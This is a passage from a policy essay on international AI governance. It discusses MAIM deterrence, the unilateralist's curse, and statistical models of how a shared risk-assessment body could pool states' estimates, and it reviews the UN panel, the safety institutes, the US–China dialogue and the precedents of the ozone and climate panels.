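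Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on disrupting projects early, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. They agree that poor observation raises the risk of conflict, but think this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons but has not specified the threshold, and no rival has tested it. They add that even a state determined to race would have to spend resources protecting its project, which would slow the project down.

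They are right that false alarms would be a danger even without MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps could reduce that danger. But an ambiguous threshold leaves each government to estimate for itself where the line is, and the most alarmed one will act first. Ambiguity has worked reasonably well for attacks on power grids because everyone can recognise a blackout. Automated research is much harder to recognise from outside, as the earlier discussion of what states can observe suggests.

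Two later RAND proposals would reduce the need for sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack because of a doubtful report. These proposals differ from MAIM partly over whether protection calms or frightens a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protected AI projects could look like a bid for dominance. The effect probably depends on what states protect, since an underground data centre might threaten a rival but backup power for hospitals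 does not.

### Lone actors who were right

The case for vetoes and sabotage rests on the assumption that a state acting alone is likely to do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support this. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them, and it is unclear whether following the principle of conformity would have made things better overall.

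Bostrom and colleagues' main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept silent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have supported him, since many outsiders would probably have wanted to know. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* argues that the case does not fit the model, because many of those who kept silent had taken part in the conduct the papers exposed.

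The essay itself makes the objection more forcefully. It lists Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov among many people who did great good by acting alone. It argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage such people, and that a general rule against acting alone would add another obstacle. In the few areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, it recommends arguing from specific harms instead.

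Neither side can easily use Petrov as an example. He was a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and declined to pass it on. The warning might have led to a launch, so he was closer to a spoiler than to someone who launches against the wishes of others, and the step he helped to prevent was a terrible one. His case supports giving several people the power to stop an attack, including an attack on a data centre, but it is little help in deciding who should be free to build a data centre.

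Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember successful mavericks more readily than failed ones, especially if the successes were rarer but more dramatic. Past societies may also have held back independent thinkers so strongly that the curse moved the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. In that case, the curse could have done good on balance in the past and still be worth correcting where those restraints have weakened. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in science the restraints have weakened greatly since the Enlightenment, and that prizes now reward whoever makes a discovery first.

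This reply is stronger for governments than for individuals. Ellsberg and Tubman risked prison or worse. A powerful state that releases a dangerous AI system faces foreign criticism and perhaps sanctions, but not prison, and its own citizens may approve. Its main restraint is cost, so the pressures that made lone action too rare among dissidents are much weaker among the states most able to build frontier AI.

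Commenters on the forum essay disagree about whether technology has changed the balance. One accepts that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't". This commenter argues that new inventions could end human history or make it secure, whereas the inventor of the machine gun only hastened something that somebody else would have made. Another thinks the effects of technology are becoming more global and irreversible, citing fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and microplastics. A sceptic replies that every age could have made the same claim, that people have always feared innovation, and that committees have a poor record too.

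Past fears often proved exaggerated, as the sceptic says, but this is weak evidence about harms that can happen only once, because a society that suffered one might not survive to record it. A better test, used earlier for the four decisions on AI, is whether a step affects everyone and cannot be undone. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities meets this test. Most uses of AI within one country do not, so acting alone should remain the norm for most of what governments do with AI.

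### What delay costs

If the step is good, holding back does harm, and those who favour speed think the harm is large. The higher incomes and new medicines that Barnett had in mind would come later, and some people would die of diseases that AI would otherwise have helped cure in time. Kreps would add that a slower race harms security by prolonging states' uncertainty about their rivals.

MIRI criticises MAIM and wants stronger limits, but its essay concedes that these would delay some other benefits of advanced AI. It proposes red lines much earlier in development, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because other states could monitor these more easily. Frelinger and Mueller also hold that a strategy for stability should avoid disruption to American technological progress.

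The harm from a wrong veto depends on whether states can reconsider. Suppose the five states vote every year on a step with V* = +1, make fresh errors each time and lose 5% of the step's remaining value with each year of delay. Under unanimity, they approve it after an average wait of about 1.4 years and lose about 6% of its value. If twenty states must agree, the average wait is about 31 years and they lose about 60%. With a single final vote, the average loss would be 57.8% for five states and 96.8% for twenty.

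When every state must agree, voting repeatedly adds little risk of approving a harmful step. Over ten annual votes, the five states approve a good step 99.6% of the time and a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. The results are much worse over ten years if any one state can act alone.

As with repeated decisions to act, these results depend on new evidence. If a government refuses out of habit, or because the step would hurt its interests, the delay could last indefinitely. The five-year term in Finke's proposal forces governments to revisit the question, but they could still refuse for the same reasons.

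## What a shared assessment body could correct

Voting again on the same question helps only if states have learned something since the last vote, and each state may have learned something different. A shared assessment body pools evidence from many states and publishes a common judgment of risk. Bostrom and colleagues treat the sharing of data and reasoning, which they call collective deliberation, as the first line of defence against the curse. Unlike a vote or a veto, sharing evidence can improve each state's estimate.

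### How pooling reduces the risk

Suppose five states study the same step. Each sends the body its estimate of the true value, V*, with the evidence behind it. The body publishes the average of the five estimates, and each state takes the step only if that average is above zero, whatever its own estimate was. The group now has one chance to blunder instead of five, and that chance is smaller because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

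They cancel only if states make different mistakes. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, and a share c of that variance is common to all N states, the average has a variance of c + (1 − c)/N. With normal errors, the chance that the states take the step is therefore

P = 1 − Φ(−V* / √(c + (1 − c)/N))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table applies the formula to V* = −1. These are original calculations, as are the other percentages for the example below.

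| Share of error variance common to all | Each of five states acts on its own estimate | Five states act on the pooled average | Twenty states act on the pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
| A quarter | 49.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Half | 41.4% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| Three quarters | 32.5% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| All | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If the states' errors are independent, pooling their assessments cuts the chance of the harmful step from 57.8% to 1.3%. If the states share half their error variance, pooling cuts the chance from 41.4% to 9.8%, because averaging does not reduce the shared part of the error. Adding fifteen more states would lower the chance only to 8.4%, and no number of states would bring it below 7.9%. A body with members from every continent would therefore correct less than its membership suggests if they all relied on the same experts.

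Pooling does not make the group too cautious. When one named state decides, a step with V* = +1 goes ahead 84.1% of the time. With pooling, it goes ahead 98.7% of the time if the states' errors are independent and 90.2% of the time if half the error variance is shared.

A majority vote among the five states would already cut the chance of the harmful step to 3.1%, so pooling adds little accuracy. Its larger advantage is political, because a vote restrains the most optimistic state only if that state agrees to obey the result, while a convincing assessment may change its mind. The body can also use evidence from countries that could never build frontier AI.

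### What the body would need

A shared assessment body would benefit most from access to unreleased systems, because testing them produces evidence that the states' advisers do not already share. Suppose five states share half their error variance, and the body adds its own test, with an independent error half as large as one state's. If the body weights each source by its accuracy, the chance of the harmful step falls from 9.8% to 0.9%. A body that only reviewed published research would usually learn about a system after the decision to release it.

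The governments also have to estimate the same quantity. If one reports the probability of a catastrophe within 25 years and another reports the expected cost of cyberattacks, the body cannot average the two.

The published judgment should state a probability, or whether the risk exceeds an agreed threshold, because a survey of expert views leaves each government to draw its own conclusion. Suppose the body's average stays equally accurate, but each of the five states makes an independent error in interpreting it, half as large as the error in its original estimate. At least one of them would decide to take the harmful step about 22% of the time, compared with 1.3% if they all interpreted the judgment the same way. Governments would probably make such errors, since people often still disagree after thorough briefings and joint discussion, as Bostrom and colleagues note.

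The body's members need to be independent of governments and companies, because anyone who can change the published figure can influence every state that relies on it.

Finally, states have to follow the shared judgment. If four of the five states follow the pooled average and the fifth follows its own estimate, the chance of the harmful step is about 16%, much the same as if the fifth state were the only one able to act. If two states follow their own estimates, the chance is about 29%. The United States and China matter most for frontier AI, so a body that persuaded every state except those two would correct very little.

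### The bodies that exist

Four international efforts come closest to a shared assessment body for AI.

| Body | Who takes part | Access to unreleased systems | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with an advisory panel nominated by governments | None of its own | A review of published evidence and expert disagreement |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | None in its mandate | An annual summary that recommends no policy |
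| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Government institutes, including the American one but no Chinese one | Some members, where companies agree | Joint testing exercises and methods |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | None announced | Official statements |

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, described the 2024 interim version as the international community's first attempt to build a shared scientific understanding of advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, before a summit in France, and the second in February 2026. In the UK government's announcement of the 2025 edition, Bengio called it a common basis for policymakers around the world.

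The International AI Safety Report reviews published research and does not recommend policies. According to the 2025 edition, some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. This is a fair account of the field, but three governments could quote it in support of three different policies.

The second body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out its mandate. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which analyses existing research. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The mandate excludes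 military AI and does not provide for testing systems or obtaining companies' data.

The UN General Assembly adopted this mandate without a vote in August 2025, but by February 2026 the United States opposed the panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the members and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate Lauren Lovelace said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and she criticised how the UN had chosen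 the members.

Governments cede no authority over AI to the panel. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and governments remain free to ignore its findings. But an American government that distrusts the panel's members is unlikely to replace its own estimate with the panel's.

The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for a UN conference on AI governance. Its central warning, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel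 also warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

A government would learn from these warnings that the danger is real and unresolved, but not whether a particular training run or release is worth the risk. An optimistic government could accept them all and still put V* above zero, since no technology is guaranteed to be safe. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

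The network of national institutes has the best access. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2024 the British and American institutes were able to test a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release because the companies agreed to it. The network has also run joint exercises to make tests comparable between countries, which is the closest thing so far to a common measure of risk.

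But it does not issue a common judgment, and the institutes are mostly advisory. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, calls on governments to give the institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis. China's absence is the larger gap. A pooled estimate from ten allies would leave out the only country besides the United States that trains frontier models, and Beijing would have little reason to trust it.

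### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue between the United States and China is the only one of the four in which both leading AI powers take part as governments. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, along with the channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed both but avoided endorsing Trump's term, saying only that it respected the American wording.

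In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the talks to try to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgment in control, alert each other to serious incidents and share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing methods could help a good deal. If the two states pooled independent estimates and both acted on the average, the chance of a harmful step in the example would fall from 29.2% to 7.9%. If half their error variance were shared, it would fall from 25.5% to 12.4%. But states that adopt the same tests also adopt the same blind spots, which increases the shared part of their error.

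So far the United States and China have agreed to exchange methods and warnings, but not estimates of risk. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted after the September announcement that neither side had said which incidents would justify using the warning channel, what information it would share, or when the channel would open.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described what the channel still lacks in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it might not know about them. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and technical staff would have to run the system. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.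 Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He still expected the talks to help both governments understand the risks.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He called this one of the trip's main achievements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. On the same visit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good", which is about as high a public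 estimate of V* as any head of government has given.

The dialogue therefore has the right members but meets almost none of the other requirements. It could still become more useful than the scientific bodies, because the two governments can order tests of unreleased systems that outside experts are not allowed to access.

### Ozone and climate

AI assessment bodies are too new to have a record of changing what states do. Older assessment bodies are a better guide, and the usual comparison is between those for the ozone layer and those for the climate.

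The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has assessment panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties must review their controls at least every four years using current evidence. The panels first reported in 1989. In 1990 the parties replaced a planned 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals, with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

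The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has high scientific standing and has produced six major assessments. Yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since its first assessment in 1990.

In *Ozone and Climate* (2006), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann compared the histories of ozone and climate policy and analysed media coverage. He found that governments agreed on ambitious ozone controls while the science was still uncertain, but on much weaker climate measures despite a large scientific consensus. He credits the success on ozone to public expectations and pressure from leading countries, rather than to a clearer consensus from the ozone panels.

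States signed the Montreal Protocol two years before its assessment panels reported, so those reports could not have prompted the agreement, though they may have helped to tighten its controls afterwards. With only two cases, ozone and climate, nobody can separate the panels' influence from everything else that differed. For example, a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and substitutes became available fairly soon, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels.

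AI is more like climate change than ozone depletion in that the states that would have to hold back expect large private gains from going ahead. As with ozone, though, very few producers matter. The ozone panels also told governments where industry could already do without the chemicals, while climate scientists could not give them a comparable practical answer. An AI panel might have more effect by telling governments which safety tests work, or which dangerous experiments developers can avoid without losing much, than by repeating how large the danger is.

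An experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), supports the case for a stated threshold. Volunteers could each give up money to keep their group from crossing a threshold beyond which everyone lost. Groups that knew where the threshold lay nearly always cooperated enough to avoid it, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain.

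If governments behave like the participants, further evidence that an AI catastrophe would be terrible may do little to change their decisions. Evidence about which capability or scale of training would cause one could change them a lot, but it is much harder to get. The experimenter also knew the right answer and told the participants, and no AI panel could do that.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is more optimistic, but on weaker evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that climate and biodiversity show how balancing political legitimacy and scientific credibility can spur collective action. That may be true of treaties, but the emissions figures show that signing them can fall far short of solving a problem.

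Wilkinson and colleagues think assessments matter mainly after a disaster. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when technical expertise and monitoring already exist. All three cases are crises, so they cannot show how often assessment prevents one. The conclusion is still a reason to build a shared assessment body early, even if every government ignores its assessments at first.

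### Withheld and slanted evidence

A shared assessment body depends on the evidence states send it, and they may prefer to keep it to themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, sees no reason to bind them by international agreement. Private companies, rather than governments, hold most of the relevant data.

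States that simply withhold their estimates do less harm than might be expected. If one of five states sends no estimate and the others act on the average of the other four independent estimates, the chance of the harmful step rises from 1.3% to 2.3%. If three send none, it rises to 7.9%.

Selective silence is much worse. Suppose each state submits its estimate only when that estimate favours going ahead. Every estimate the body receives is then above zero, and so is their average. Unless the body allows for the missing reports, it will approve the step whenever even one state is optimistic, which happens 57.8% of the time. The curse then returns in full, and the decision also carries a scientific institution's endorsement. A body can guard against this by asking every member for an estimate before each decision and publishing who declined.

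States could also exaggerate their estimates. The damage depends on how the body combines them, as the table shows for a case where five states have independent errors and one overstates its estimate.

| How the body combines estimates | All five honest | One overstates by 2 | One overstates by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.3% | 9.0% | 50.0% |
| Median | 3.1% | 10.4% | 12.1% |

A modest exaggeration distorts the average and the median about equally. But a state can shift the average further by exaggerating more, while the median limits how much one dishonest state can distort the result. A body that expects rivals among its members should probably use the median, even though it is slightly less accurate when everyone is honest. The median also offers protection when a state that lags behind exaggerates the danger to slow the leader, a distortion that would lead the body to reject good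 steps.

### Secrets, politics and delay

Sharing evidence can itself be dangerous. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' scenarios, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help anyone who wants a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

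An assessment body would put more people in that scientist's position. If releasing a secret has a value of −2, the chance that at least one person who knows it wrongly thinks release worthwhile is 10.9% with five people and 60% with a panel of 40. Both figures assume that people's errors are independent and that each person acts on their own judgment. Confidentiality rules would lower both figures, but a large and varied membership, which helps the body judge well, also makes secrets harder to keep.

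States could reduce this danger by submitting estimates without the evidence behind them, but the body could not check those estimates, which would make exaggeration easier. Alternatively, a few inspectors could test a system on the developer's premises and report only the results. Triolo thinks even the modest US–China incident channel will last only if it protects sensitive information well.

Political influence is a danger even when nobody lies. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN panel because of the member Russia had nominated, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The British representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. Oweke calls the balance fragile because governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while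 scientists need freedom from political pressure to be credible.

The UN panel has some protection, including disclosure rules and a limit of two members per country, but it also has weak points. The resolution encourages companies as well as states to support the panel's work through voluntary contributions, although these must be public. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review in its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027, so members know that governments could change or end their mandate.

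The IPCC has governments approve the summary of each assessment line by line. This makes the text harder for them to disown, but it also lets any government press for softer wording. That drawback would be more serious for AI than for climate, because the states with the most to lose from a blunt finding would be the ones building the systems.

Slowness may be the most serious weakness. The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and will deliver its next one for a meeting in May 2027. That ten-month gap is more than twice the average lag Epoch AI found between the best closed models and the best open ones. Between two annual reports, a developer could release a new kind of system and others could publish the weights of a similar one. The panel can issue shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which would help if its members had systems to test.

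The panel itself warns that conclusive evidence may come too late for governments to use. In the model, a body that waits for better evidence narrows the spread of its estimates, but states can act in the meantime. The body would therefore have to publish early estimates with a wide margin of error and correct them later. Scientists are often reluctant to do this, and a government that dislikes the first figure will use the correction against the body.

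### States that accept the finding and act anyway

An assessment body corrects errors about V*, so it cannot stop a state that acts for the sake of a large private gain.

American policy towards China in late 2026 shows how a government might take a risk seriously without changing course. Bessent said both sides had to work together to reduce the dangers of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition for supremacy. On 16 November, in the week of the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent.

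Bessent described America's lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. On that reasoning, a pooled finding that the next generation of models will be dangerous is an argument for building it first. The finding would slow the United States only if it came with evidence that China had stopped too. An assessment body could provide that evidence if its inspectors were allowed into both countries' data centres.
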